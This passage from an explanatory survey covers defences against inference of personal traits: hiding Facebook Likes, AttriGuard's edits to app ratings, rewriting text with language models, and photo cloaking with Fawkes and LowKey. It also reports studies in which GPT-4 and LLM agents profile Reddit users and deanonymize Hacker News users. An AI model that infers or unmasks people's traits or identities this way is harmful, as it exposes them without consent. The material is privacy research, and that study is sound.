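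In the shuffled data, users had to hide fewer than two Likes on average to leave the top 10 per cent for all but three traits, and fewer than four for those three. Real users had to hide more for every trait, probably because a real user who has Liked one page that predicts a trait has often Liked several. In the shuffled data, having one such Like does not make a second more likely, so a user who reaches the top 10 per cent through a chance combination of Likes can leave it by hiding one or two.

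The difference was smaller when the researchers compared shares of profiles instead of numbers of Likes. For lesbians it almost disappeared, because the real users in the top 10 per cent had twice as many Likes as the shuffled ones.

### True inferences are harder to hide

For 20 of the 23 traits, users the model classified correctly would have had to hide more Likes to change its prediction than users it misclassified. Muslims correctly identified as Muslim would have had to hide an average of 27.8 Likes, a fifth of their profiles, compared with 2.9 for non-Muslims misclassified as Muslim. The exceptions were high IQ, very high neuroticism and, by a tiny margin, drug use.

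Chen and colleagues offered two explanations. People who really have a trait may show it throughout their behaviour, so hiding a few Likes leaves plenty of other evidence. Alternatively, the users wrongly targeted may be nearer the cutoff. A model that ranks people well places most of those with the trait at the top of the targeted group and most of those without it near the bottom, where a small reduction in score is enough to remove them.

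The two explanations are closely connected because a score is a sum of weights, so a person with many telltale Likes usually has a high score. They differ when a person's high score comes from one or two very large weights, because that person may be far above the cutoff and still avoid the prediction by hiding one Like. Chen and colleagues did not settle how much each explanation contributed. The number of Muslims was also small (about 580 of 11,600 users), so that case is a weak basis for a general rule.

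Averaging gay and straight users together can overstate how much hiding a few Likes protects gay users. Gay Times reported that hiding 3.5 Likes on average would stop Facebook from deducing that a user was gay. That figure comes from the model that combined men and women, and about five in six of the people included in the average were straight. Gay and lesbian users whom the model had identified correctly would have had to hide an average of 6.6 Likes. The model was also the researchers' own, and Facebook may have used a different one.

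### How a platform could make hiding harder

Some companies might offer cloaking because they think it is right, or because it would please customers and few would use it. Chen and colleagues also considered a company that wanted to appear to give users control while discouraging them from using it. Such a company could keep the cloaking device and change the model behind it.

Their example was a switch from logistic regression to naive Bayes, which treats correlated Likes differently. Suppose many people who Like a singer also Like the singer's albums, tours and fan pages. Logistic regression divides the weight of what these Likes jointly reveal among them, while naive Bayes gives each one the full weight. Naive Bayes therefore counts the same evidence many times for a fan of the singer, and if the fan hides one of the Likes, the others still count toward the prediction.

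For example, a user might have ten correlated Likes and one separate Like with a weight of 3, and the model might target anyone who scores above 2.

| | Ten Likes share the credit | Each Like gets full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each correlated Like | 0.1 | 1 |
| User's score | 4 | 13 |
| Score after hiding the separate Like | 1 | 10 |
| Further Likes to hide | 0 | 8 |
| Cloaking effort | 1 | 9 |

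The effort increases in the example because the ten correlated weights grow while the weight of the separate Like and the cutoff stay the same. Larger weights alone would not increase the effort, since multiplying every weight and the cutoff by the same number changes no decision.

In practice the cutoff would differ between the two models, because it depends on other users' scores, and naive Bayes double-counts their Likes too. Suppose the user at the cutoff has the separate Like and only four of the ten correlated ones. That user scores 3.4 under the first model and 7 under the second. Under the second model, the user with all eleven Likes now has to hide the separate Like and three others to get from 13 down to 7. The number of Likes to hide therefore rises from one to four, rather than from one to nine as it did with the cutoff fixed at 2. Double counting makes cloaking harder to the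 extent that it spreads out the top scores and leaves the highest-scoring users further above the cutoff.

In the 2015 working paper, the average cloaking effort for the Facebook data rose from 7.5 Likes to 56.8. A shorter version by Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016), presented at a workshop under the same title, gives 50.6 instead of 56.8. The figures for logistic regression are identical in the two versions, but many of those for naive Bayes changed. For very high neuroticism, the figure fell from 254 Likes to 125. The abstract of the 2017 journal article says only that users had to cloak "substantially more information".

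About 50 is thus a fair summary of the average, but a few extreme traits pull it up. The median across the 23 traits was about 26 Likes in both versions. An ordinary logistic regression trained directly on Likes, without SVD, required only 5.5 on average, so the increase does come from naive Bayes and not from abandoning the compressed data. (Spam senders also had to change more words to get past naive Bayes than past logistic regression.)

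It is less clear whether the platform would lose much accuracy. Chen and colleagues put the average loss, excluding gender, at 5 per cent and called it small. Their results table shows a larger drop, again excluding gender, from an average of 72 per cent of pairs ranked correctly by the SVD model to 65 per cent by naive Bayes. Guessing would rank 50 per cent correctly, so the platform would lose almost a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

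The loss also varies greatly between traits. The table uses the 2015 figures throughout.

| Inference | Effort, SVD model | Effort, naive Bayes | Pairs ranked correctly, SVD model | Pairs ranked correctly, naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 10.0 | 377.4 | 92% | 67% |
| Very high neuroticism | 9.1 | 254.5 | 67% | 52% |
| Single | 13.7 | 105.8 | 64% | 64% |
| Democrat | 8.5 | 61.7 | 89% | 82% |
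| Muslim | 11.7 | 31.1 | 95% | 89% |
| IQ below 90 | 6.9 | 21.6 | 63% | 57% |

The two largest increases came with severe losses of accuracy. Naive Bayes was barely better than guessing at identifying neurotic users, so few advertisers would have reason to use it for that. The countermove looks much more practical for relationship status, where the effort rose almost eightfold with no loss of accuracy. It is also plausible for political party and religion. Under naive Bayes, a person classified as Muslim would have had to hide 46 per cent of their Likes on average.

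The increase for gender has another cause besides the double counting of each person's Likes. Users targeted as female would have had to hide 377 Likes, but the average user in the gender data had only 209 in total. The top 10 per cent under naive Bayes must therefore have been unusually active users, who had many more Likes to add up. Part of the difference between the two models thus comes from targeting different people.

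Measuring effort as a share of each profile partly corrects for this. The average then rose from 3.1 to 14.8 per cent, a factor of five instead of seven or eight. The countermove still works, but following the same users under both models would have better isolated the effect of double counting.

### Unequal costs, retraining and other users

Chen and colleagues treated hiding any Like as an equal loss, because they did not know how much each one mattered to its owner. Friends can still see a cloaked Like, so the loss is less obvious than if it were deleted, but the platform may also stop using it to recommend music or events. Someone might rather hide three old Likes for brands than one for a favourite band. If Likes were weighted by how much they mattered, choosing the set with the smallest total loss would again be a knapsack problem. The researchers expected that taking users' preferences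 into account could change the results considerably.

Chen and colleagues also assumed that the model stayed the same, and did not study what happens if it is retrained without the cloaked Likes. Their assumption is reasonable if the platform rarely retrains the model, or if it ignores cloaked Likes only when scoring people and still uses them for training. But if cloaked Likes are also removed from the training data, and many people with a trait hide the same pages, those pages will be less strongly associated with the trait in the data and the next model will rely on other pages. Users who had hidden enough Likes to evade the old model might then have to hide a different set.

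They also did not consider many users cloaking at once. If a platform always targets the top 10 per cent, someone else takes the place of each user who leaves that group. Suppose the platform has 100 users and targets ten, and the eleventh has a score of 3.0 and the twelfth 2.8. All ten hide just enough Likes to lower their scores to 2.9. The platform now targets the user with 3.0 and nine of the ten who hid Likes. A fixed cutoff, such as an estimated probability of 80 per cent, would avoid this problem because one person's score would not affect the decision about anyone else.

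The model used only the Likes a person had. A platform could also treat the absence of a very popular Like as evidence, so hiding that Like would remove one piece of evidence but add another. Platforms also know who users' friends are, and if a model used this information, a person might be able to evade it only by removing friends.

Finally, the calculation applies to a profile at one moment. *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (Goethals, Matz and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when a user who has hidden the right Likes later clicks new ones.

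## How long hidden Likes protect a user, and what else is lost

Hiding a few Likes can take a user below a model's cutoff, but most users keep Liking pages afterward. Chen and colleagues had warned that the model might target the same person again later if the hidden Likes left out closely related pages. Goethals and colleagues, in a study published in *Big Data* in 2025, measured how quickly that happens and tested hiding the related pages as well. Goethals's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society*, reported the same results and added a control experiment.

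### Withheld Likes as future clicks

The data again came from myPersonality, from 220,489 volunteers in the United States. The researchers excluded users and pages with fewer than ten Likes, which left 115,326 pages. They trained logistic regression models on two-thirds of the users and tested them on the rest. They counted a trait as inferred if a user's score was above the 95th percentile of the training scores, a stricter cutoff than the top 10 per cent in the earlier study.

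| Inference | Users who have the trait | Pairs ranked correctly | Likes to hide, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 38.4% | 95.2% | 8 |
| Female | 61.6% | 95.2% | 6 |
| Gay man (among men) | 4.7% | 89.4% | 4 |
| Lesbian (among women) | 2.7% | 77.8% | 2 |
| Democrat | 17.3% | 77.3% | 3 |
| Republican | 10.2% | 82.1% | 6 |

The Likes carried no dates, so the researchers could not follow anyone's real clicks over time. They simulated the future instead:

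1. They withheld a random half of each user's Likes.
2. They trained the model on the other half and found the test users whom it flagged.
3. For each of these users, they hid enough Likes to bring the score below the cutoff.
4. They returned the withheld Likes step by step, as if the user had just clicked them, and checked whether the model flagged the user again.

By the end, each user's profile had doubled in size.

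### Hiding a whole group of Likes

Goethals and colleagues compared two ways to carry out the third step. The first, taken from Chen and colleagues, hides from the model only the Likes that tip the decision. The second also hides every other Like in the same groups as those Likes, including any the user adds later.

To form the groups, the researchers used *non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF). The method starts from a table of users and pages, with a 1 for every Like and a 0 everywhere else. It then looks for two much smaller tables that together come close to reproducing the large one. One holds each user's interest in each of 50 groups, and the other holds each page's weight in each group. If $u_{ik}$ is the interest of user $i$ in group $k$, and $p_{kj}$ is the weight of page $j$ in that group, then

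$$x_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{50} u_{ik}\,p_{kj}, \qquad u_{ik}\ge 0,\ p_{kj}\ge 0.$$

Suppose a user's interest in two groups is 0.8 and 0.5, and a page has weights of 0.6 and 0.2 in those groups. The estimate for that user and page is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.58. A program adjusts all the numbers until the estimates are as close as possible to the real 1s and 0s. It has no information about the subject of any page, so it gives two pages high weights in the same group only because the same people tend to Like both.

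SVD, which Kosinski and colleagues used, allows negative numbers, so one group can cancel part of another. In NMF the groups can only add to each other, which usually makes them easier to interpret. Goethals and colleagues then assigned each page to the group in which it had the highest weight. With 50 groups, each group has about 2,300 pages on average.

The number of groups determines how much a user gives up. With a single group, hiding one Like would hide the whole profile, and with as many groups as pages, the second strategy would be the same as the first. The researchers did not test other numbers because they only wanted to know whether grouping could help.

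### John's score

One test user, whom Goethals and colleagues call John, had 175 Likes. The model at first received 88 of them and classified him as a Republican.

| | Cutoff | Nothing hidden | Two Likes hidden | Two groups hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 88 Likes | 0.148 | 0.161 | 0.140 | 0.120 |
| All 175 Likes | 0.194 | 0.260 | 0.225 | 0.126 |

John's first score, read as a probability, means he had only about a one in six chance of being a Republican, but it still put him among the highest-ranked users. Hiding his Likes for "Conservative" and for the fast-food chain "Chick-fil-A" lowered the score to 0.140, just under the cutoff.

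Then the other 87 Likes were added back, including "Sarah Palin", "Pro-Life Rocks" and "The Tea Party Patriots". Everyone else's profile had grown too, which raised the cutoff to 0.194. But John's score had risen faster, to 0.225, so the model targeted him again even though the first two Likes were still hidden.

Under the second strategy, "Conservative" brought with it a group of right-wing pages, such as "Fox News" and "Mitt Romney". "Chick-fil-A" brought a group that included "The Bible" and several Christian bands. Hiding both groups removed 14 more Likes at once. By the end it had removed 29 in total, and John scored 0.126, well below the new cutoff. (That count leaves him with 146 visible Likes, as in the thesis's diagram, though the accompanying text gives 149.)

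John's score hardly moved because the model also ignored 13 of his new Likes. With only two Likes hidden, his score rose from 0.140 to 0.225. A similar rise from 0.120 would have taken him to about 0.20, slightly above the cutoff, despite the 16 Likes he had hidden at the start.

### How quickly the protection wore off

John was typical. Among users whom the model had classified as male, only 57.6 per cent were still hidden after a tenth of the withheld Likes had returned. For a man with the average number of Likes, about 87, a tenth of the withheld Likes is roughly four clicks. Once all the Likes had returned, 21.5 per cent were still hidden, compared with 86.6 per cent under group hiding.

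The pattern was the same for women and for both political parties. More than 80 per cent of the users classified as Republican became targets again if they had hidden only the Likes needed to change the classifier's decision.

These percentages cover only users whom the model would have flagged at both the start and the end if they had hidden nothing. This restriction is a sensible way to isolate the effect of hiding, but it excludes people who would have dropped below the cutoff anyway as their profiles grew. A user who hides Likes today cannot know which group they are in, and on average would be somewhat less likely to be flagged later than the percentages suggest.

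Hiding individual Likes protected users longest against inferences about sexual orientation, especially the inference that a woman was lesbian. Group hiding still did better, but by a smaller margin. Goethals and colleagues suspected that this was because few of the women flagged as lesbian were lesbian, and their figures support this. The model flagged 7.9 per cent of the women in the test data, while only 2.7 per cent of all the women were lesbian, so at least about two-thirds of the flags must have been wrong.

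Wrong inferences stay hidden longer than correct ones. When users hid only individual Likes, those whom the model had classified correctly were more likely to become targets again than those it had misclassified. Someone who has a trait will probably go on Liking pages that reveal it, whereas a misclassified user may have reached the top 5 per cent through a few unusual Likes. Correct inferences were also harder to hide at the outset in the study by Chen and colleagues, so users who have the trait are at a disadvantage both initially and later. Group hiding almost removed the later disadvantage.

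### Why the groups matter

Group hiding removes many more Likes, so it might work simply by leaving the model with less data. To test this, Goethals ran a control experiment in the thesis that hid the Likes that tipped the decision, then hid others at random until the total matched that of group hiding. This protected users a little longer than hiding those Likes alone, but much less than group hiding did for all six inferences. The difference was especially large for gender and politics.

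Protection also depended on how the pages were grouped. Facebook had its own categories for pages, such as "Public Figure" and "Musician/Band", which a platform could use without any calculation. Hiding Likes by these categories removed more pages on average than using the NMF groups, but protected users less. A category like "Public Figure" includes Sarah Palin alongside people of every political persuasion, so hiding it removes many irrelevant Likes while leaving many of the revealing ones in other categories.

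Another remedy was a wider safety margin. Hiding as few Likes as possible leaves a user just under the cutoff, and a few new Likes can push them back over it. Goethals and colleagues therefore tried hiding enough Likes to take each user below the 90th percentile, while the model still targeted everyone above the 95th. This helped at first, but the protection wore off quickly as Likes accumulated, because the margin was fixed and each new Like that raised the user's score used up part of it.

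For a very small number of women flagged as lesbian, hiding groups of Likes failed where hiding individual Likes had succeeded, even before any new Likes arrived. This is probably because a group can contain Likes with negative weights, which count against the inference. Suppose a user scores 2.3 and the cutoff is 1.5. Hiding two Likes with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 lowers the score to 1.4. If their group also contains a Like with a weight of −0.3, hiding the whole group lowers the score only to 1.7. A platform could avoid this by checking the score after hiding the group and leaving Likes with negative weights visible.

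### What other predictions lose

A platform can use the same Likes to recommend music or news that the user wants. By the end of the simulation, John had hidden about 1 per cent of his Likes under the first strategy and 17 per cent under the second.

To measure how hiding Likes affects other predictions, Goethals and colleagues trained models to predict the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The data included questionnaire scores on these traits for 137,529 users. The researchers hid the Likes of users flagged for gender, politics or sexual orientation in each of the two ways, then checked how closely the predicted personality scores still correlated with the questionnaire scores.

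Group hiding reduced the correlations more than hiding individual Likes did. The reduction was largest when users hid their gender and second largest when they hid their politics, but it was fairly small in most cases. Some reduction may be unavoidable because traits are related. If men and women differ on average in some aspect of personality, hiding a user's gender also makes that aspect harder to predict.

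Goethals and colleagues cautioned that they could not judge how much these small losses would matter to users. The test may also understate the losses, because a model can draw on Likes of every kind to predict a broad trait such as openness, while recommendations depend on more specific Likes. If John wants to hear about new albums by Christian bands, hiding the whole group removes the Likes that a music recommender would need, even if the prediction of his openness barely changes.

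### Simulated and real behaviour

The withheld Likes were a random half of each profile, so the "new" clicks resembled the old ones, but real interests change. A user who loses interest in politics might stay hidden after concealing two Likes, while one who takes up a new cause might Like revealing pages in groups that are still visible. The simulation has no dates, so it measures protection only in clicks and does not show whether a typical user would double their Likes in six months or in five years.

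Every page already existed in the data, which gave group hiding an advantage it might not have in practice. A real platform would have to assign new pages to groups as people created them. Goethals acknowledged that the groups would need continual updating, but thought this would be much more efficient than repeating the hiding for every unwanted inference.

Hiding individual Likes repeatedly could still work well for a user who cares about only one or two traits. The low figure of 21.5 per cent comes from a simulation in which each user chose only once which Likes to hide. If the platform had instead recalculated after every new Like, John could have hidden another Like or two whenever his score passed the cutoff, and kept more of his profile available for recommendations.

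The data are also old, collected by the myPersonality project until 2012, and cover only Likes. Goethals noted that people follow, comment and share for different reasons, and that the users of Instagram and TikTok differ from those of Facebook. New behaviour should replace hidden evidence on any platform where people keep leaving data, but the rates could be quite different.

The users who hid Likes in the simulation were not among those whose data trained the model, so their choices could not affect its weights. In the 2023 preprint, Goethals and colleagues also did not consider a platform that learns from the act of hiding. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are Republicans, and 5 per cent of them hide the group of right-wing pages, compared with 1 per cent of everyone else. Five Republicans and nine others then hide the group, so a user who hides it has a 36 per cent chance of being a Republican,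 more than twice the score that made John a target.

Hiding Likes in groups could make this problem worse, because a request to hide one political group is a clearer signal than a request to hide a fast-food chain. The signal would weaken if many people hid the group for other reasons, or if the platform hid several unrelated groups with it. A platform that promised to ignore hidden Likes would also have to ignore the requests to hide them.

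### Control over inferred traits in 2026

All of this depends on the platform's cooperation. In 2022 Facebook took a different approach and stopped letting advertisers choose their audience by interests linked to health, race, politics, religion or sexual orientation. The Markup, a non-profit news organisation, found that "Hispanic Culture" was no longer an option but "Spanish Language" still was. Facebook later removed more categories. Goethals and colleagues argued that such removals could not keep up, because a model that learns who responds to an advertisement can find the same people through other Likes without using the name of the trait.

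They also thought that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation might give platforms a reason to offer cloaking. These laws give people more control over their data, and a user who can hide one trait may be less inclined to withdraw all of it.

The EU has since obtained a broader kind of choice for users under the Digital Markets Act, its law on the largest online platforms. In April 2025, the EU found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had broken this law by not giving users a proper choice about their data. According to the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025), Meta then undertook to let EU users choose, from January 2026, between sharing all their data and seeing fully personalised advertisements, or sharing less and seeing less personalised ones. The Commission planned to collect evidence on how many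 people chose the second option and what effect it had.

That choice controls how much data is used for all of a person's advertisements, whereas cloaking targets a single inference. John could use it to make his advertisements less personal overall, but not to hide only his politics. Sharing less data also doesn't necessarily protect a particular trait. In the control experiment, users who hid mostly random Likes became targets again much more often than users who hid the same number from the right groups.

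## Hiding personal traits from models the user cannot inspect

Facebook could tell a user which Likes to hide because it knows the weights of its own model. A data broker that copies public profiles offers no such help, and its model may not be linear. Much as a spam sender would, Jia and Gong (2018), in *AttriGuard*, trained a stand-in classifier, found changes that evaded it, and relied on the same changes to fool the hidden model.

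AttriGuard runs on the user's own device, for example as a browser extension, and edits the user's public data. In Jia and Gong's test, the data were ratings of phone apps and the trait was a city where the user lived or had lived. AttriGuard doesn't need to know the user's true city because it trains its stand-in for the attacker's classifier on data from other people, who publish both their ratings and their city. Some earlier tools needed the user's true trait, so anyone who broke into them could have learned what their users wanted to hide.

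### A change for every possible answer

AttriGuard first searches for the cheapest change that would lead the stand-in to each possible answer. If $x$ is the list of the user's ratings and $C$ is the stand-in, the software looks for the change $r_i$ that solves

$$\min_{r_i}\ \lVert r_i\rVert_0 \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x+r_i)=i,$$

where $i$ is a city and $\lVert r_i\rVert_0$ is the number of ratings changed. The search follows the slope of the score, like the attacks on malware detectors, but it edits one rating at a time, choosing the one that does most to raise the stand-in's confidence in city $i$. This is fast but may miss the smallest change. Users can let the software alter existing ratings, add new ones or do both. If the stand-in already guesses city $i$, no change is necessary.

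AttriGuard then picks one of these changes at random. Ideally, each city would come up with a target probability $p_i$, such as the share of all users who live there, so that the attacker's guess would reveal little about this particular user. But pointing to some cities may require many changes. The software therefore looks for probabilities $m_i$ that are as close as possible to the targets while keeping the average number of changed ratings within a limit $\beta$:

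$$\min_m\ \sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{m_i} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i m_i\lVert r_i\rVert_0\le\beta,\quad \sum_i m_i=1.$$

The first sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the limit is too low to reach the targets, the solution is

$$m_i=\frac{p_i}{\lambda+\mu\lVert r_i\rVert_0},$$

where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are constants that make the probabilities add up to 1 and use up the whole limit. The more ratings a change involves, the further its probability falls relative to its target.

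Suppose there are three cities, each with a target probability of one-third. The stand-in already guesses the first, and it would take four changes to make it guess the second and nine to make it guess the third. Choosing equally among them would take 4.3 changes on average. With an average limit of 3, the best probabilities are 50, 30 and 20 per cent. If the changes also work on the attacker's model, the attacker will name the first city half the time instead of every time.

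### Why the changes carry over

Jia and Gong tested this on 16,238 people who had each rated about 23 apps on Google Play and whose Google+ profiles named one of 25 cities. They trained the classifiers on nine-tenths of these people and tested them on the rest. Always naming the most common city would have been right 10 per cent of the time. On unprotected data, a neural network was right 39 per cent of the time, logistic regression 43 per cent and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, 44 per cent.

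Changing an average of at most four ratings per user cut the accuracy of several attacks by about three-quarters, to roughly that of always guessing the most common city. The changes were less effective against a random forest and against an attack that first smoothed the ratings to remove entries that didn't fit a user's general pattern.

The changes carry over to other classifiers because they all learn the same relationship between apps and cities. If people in one city tend to rate a particular bus app, any reasonably accurate classifier will treat that app as evidence of living there. The stand-in and the attacker's model don't need the same training data. When Jia and Gong trained them on two groups with no users in common, the attacker's accuracy rose from about 10 per cent to just under 15.

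Changes that hide a trait from one model tend to hide it from others, but not always. Against a neural network attacker, changes chosen with a neural network stand-in protected users better than changes chosen with a logistic regression stand-in. A user who guesses the wrong type of model therefore gets less protection for the same number of changes.

Adding ratings worked better than altering existing ones, because the average user had rated only 0.23 per cent of the apps, which left far more ratings to add than to alter. But an added rating is false, and other people may rely on it when they choose an app. The test covered data that a user publishes once, and Jia and Gong warned that an attacker who watches a profile change over time could learn more.

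### Traits in ordinary writing

Text has no fixed list of entries that a writer can edit to hide a trait. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. The comment names no place, but GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre.

"Beyond Memorization: Violating Privacy via Inference with Large Language Models" was the first large measurement of how well language models infer personal traits from text. The study used 5,814 Reddit comments by 520 people, with eight traits labelled by hand, which took about 112 hours. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5 per cent of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2 per cent. It did best on sex (98 per cent) and place of birth (93 per cent), and worst on education (68 per cent) and income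 (63 per cent). It needed no training examples, whereas the models that predicted traits from Facebook Likes had to be trained on data from thousands of users.

The researchers inferred the labels themselves from reading the comments, so the 85.5 per cent measures GPT-4's agreement with careful human readers who could also see the forum names and search the web. The comments came from forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and the test left out traits that the readers could not judge with reasonable confidence, so GPT-4 would probably have been right less often about Reddit users in general.

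In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) used labels that Reddit users had given themselves and removed comments that directly stated the writer's age or sex. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, still inferred these two traits correctly in 92 per cent of cases when given a person's whole history at once, although some histories were too long for it. Newer models may do better.

Other systems look for any personal details they can find. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) had a team of AI agents read the histories of Reddit users. The agents kept an average of 86 details per person, including health conditions and relationships, and worked more than 120 times faster than human profilers at a fiftieth of the cost.

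Such details can be enough to identify a person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed links and other direct identifiers from data on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. An agent with web search identified 67 per cent of them, and 90 per cent of the names it gave were correct. Each search cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues acknowledged that people who link to their own profiles are probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

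Models in 2026 still make many mistakes, especially when they have little to read or the writer is unusual. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Claude guessed people's race from their posts with 79 per cent accuracy, which is what it would have scored by calling everyone white. It recognised 96 per cent of the white authors and did little better than chance on everyone else. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six leading models misjudged the ages of writers whose style was untypical of their age. Wrong guesses don't necessarily protect anyone, since an advertiser or employer may act on them anyway.

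### Deleting the posts that reveal a trait

The closest equivalent to hiding a few Likes is deleting a few posts. Khan and colleagues built a system that identifies the posts behind each inference, typically about 3 per cent of a person's history. Targeted Facebook users had to hide about the same share of their Likes on average. Khan's team deleted the identified posts for 30 Reddit users whose traits the system had inferred correctly, then ran the system again.

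The system still got 73 per cent of the traits right, compared with 88 per cent after the researchers deleted the same number of posts at random. Every case started as a correct guess, so part of each drop from 100 per cent may come from running the system a second time. A long history often contains other clues to the same trait, and the system may not find them all.

The standard alternative is software that masks names, places, dates and similar items. When Staab and colleagues ran a commercial tool from Microsoft Azure over the Reddit comments in their study, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from 86 to 55 per cent. The tool worked best on traits that people stated outright and barely helped with traits that human readers found hardest to infer.

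### Rewriting text until a model cannot guess

In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024), the same group used one language model to guess traits and another to remove the clues:

1. The guesser reads the text, infers as many of the chosen traits as it can and explains its reasoning.
2. The rewriter uses this explanation to remove the clues or make them vaguer.
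3. The guesser tries again on the new text, and the process repeats until it can no longer infer any of the traits or reaches a fixed number of rounds.

One example is a comment about Belgian beer by a school principal in Cape Town. The guesser used "yebo", a Zulu word for yes, as a clue, along with mentions of the coast and the local bottle stores. After the rewriter changed "yebo" to "indeed" and removed the mention of the coast, the guesses were the United States, Canada or Australia. The Azure tool masked "Belgian" and "principal" but left "yebo", and the guess was still South Africa.

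On 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4 correctly guessed 86.7 per cent of personal traits from the original text and 66.3 per cent after the Azure tool had masked it. Rewriting by GPT-4 lowered its accuracy to 45.3 per cent after three rounds and 41.6 per cent after five. When the rewriter worked without the guesser's explanations, accuracy after five rounds was about 10 percentage points higher. Rewriting removed precise information most thoroughly. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city in only 1.3 per cent of cases but the right country in 46 per cent.

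Fifty people also judged how much of the meaning survived in a separate set of synthetic texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the texts scored 0.79 after one round of rewriting, 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three. The Azure versions scored 0.47, partly because rows of asterisks are hard to read.

Using a commercial model in this way sends the private text to another company. A small model on the user's own device avoids that, but *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that repeated rewriting by small models can ruin the text. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) tried to solve this problem by training a small model through trial and error, rewarding it for rewrites that leave a guesser unsure but stay readable and close to the original.

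They tested it on synthetic comments, using the much larger model GLM-5 both to guess the traits and to score the meaning. The table shows the results for 500 texts that reveal traits only through context.

| Version of the text | Traits guessed correctly | Meaning kept (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 1.00 |
| Masked by the Azure tool | 73% | 0.90 |
| Rewritten by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 0.72 |
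| Rewritten by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.68 |
| GRASP, best balance | 38% | 0.48 |
| GRASP, most private | 33% | 0.36 |

The most private version kept only about a third of the meaning by this measure. But some of the remaining correct guesses must be luck. GLM-5's guesses about gender were correct for all of the original texts and for half of the most private ones, the accuracy expected from a coin toss. For income, accuracy fell only from 52 to 46 per cent.

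### Likes, ratings and meaning

Each of these methods measures cost in its own unit and aims at a different result.

| Method | Cost | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding Likes | 7.5 Likes on average | a score outside the model's top 10 per cent |
| AttriGuard | up to 4 changed ratings on average | guesses about as accurate as naming the most common city |
| Three rounds of rewriting by GPT-4 | a third of the meaning, as readers judged it | 45 per cent of traits guessed instead of 87 per cent |

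AttriGuard's result is harder to achieve than leaving the top 10 per cent, so the figures don't show that changing four ratings takes less effort than hiding 7.5 Likes. Unlike cloaked Likes, changed ratings and rewritten comments also affect other people who read them.

The number of changes is at least a rough guide to how much usefulness is lost. Jia and Gong measured how much several methods worsened app recommendations, and methods that changed more ratings generally did more harm. The exception was a method that changed more ratings than another but did less harm because it chose apps closer to the user's tastes.

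Averages are less informative for text, because a clue to a personal trait can be essential to a message's purpose. Someone who asks which local clinics are open on Sunday can't remove the location and still get a useful answer. Staab and colleagues gave the similar example of a person who posts an email address so that others can write to them.

### Published data and later models

A spam sender only has to beat the filter that checks the message today, but a person hiding a trait also has to contend with better models in the future, because anyone can copy published data and analyse it years later. For example, people wrote the Reddit comments in the 2023 study between 2012 and early 2016, when they could hardly have prepared for GPT-4.

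In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues made this objection to Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that make small changes to a person's pictures before they go online. A facial recognition system that learns from the altered pictures should then fail to recognise the person in an ordinary photo, such as one from a security camera. This is poisoning, as defined in the first section, because the changes enter the system's reference data.

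The researchers tested the tools on photos of celebrities, protecting one person at a time. Against a standard system, the tools raised the error rate for protected people to between 55 and 77 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for others. They then ran the tools on other people's photos and trained a system to match the altered pictures with the originals. This system's error rate was no higher for protected people than for anyone else.

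A company could also wait for a model that the cloaking doesn't fool. The April 2021 update of Fawkes completely defeated the model it targeted but failed against MagFace, published a month earlier. LowKey, from January 2021, defeated MagFace but failed against a system the researchers built from CLIP, an image model OpenAI released the same month.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues distinguished photo cloaking from evasion, which normally favours the evader because the owner has to commit to a model before the evader acts. Edited ratings and rewritten posts are forms of evasion, but anyone who saves a copy can choose a model afterwards, as with cloaked photos.

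Staab and colleagues found that more capable models were also better at anonymising text, so they expected the defence to keep pace with the threat. Better anonymisation helps protect future posts but not copies that someone has already saved. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested a system that the new version of Fawkes had completely defeated. When they protected half of a person's photos with the old version and half with the new one, the system made errors only 6 per cent of the time.

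A tool could instead alter each person's photos in a different, secret way, which would make it harder to train a system to resist the changes. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues considered this an open problem. Even with such a tool, a company could still wait for a better model. Companies also would not necessarily lose accuracy by using a more resistant model. The researchers combined one with MagFace and matched or exceeded MagFace's accuracy on ordinary photos.

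Rewriting text can protect better against later models than altering photos, because it can delete a clue, whereas the photo tools have to leave a recognisable face. No later model can find "yebo" in a comment that no longer contains it, although it may find other clues that today's guesser missed. In Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh's experiments, a rewriting model rewarded only for making the guesser wrong learned to disguise clues instead of removing them. This worked against the small guesser used in training, but GLM-5 could still interpret many of the disguised clues. It correctly guessed 43 per cent of the traits in the harder texts, compared with 38 per cent when the rewriting model was trained with the normal reward.

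How long protection has to last also depends on the trait. A model applied ten years from now to today's posts may infer where someone used to live or what they earned, which could be of little use by then. But it could also infer their current age, by adding ten years, and their place of birth, which will not have changed.
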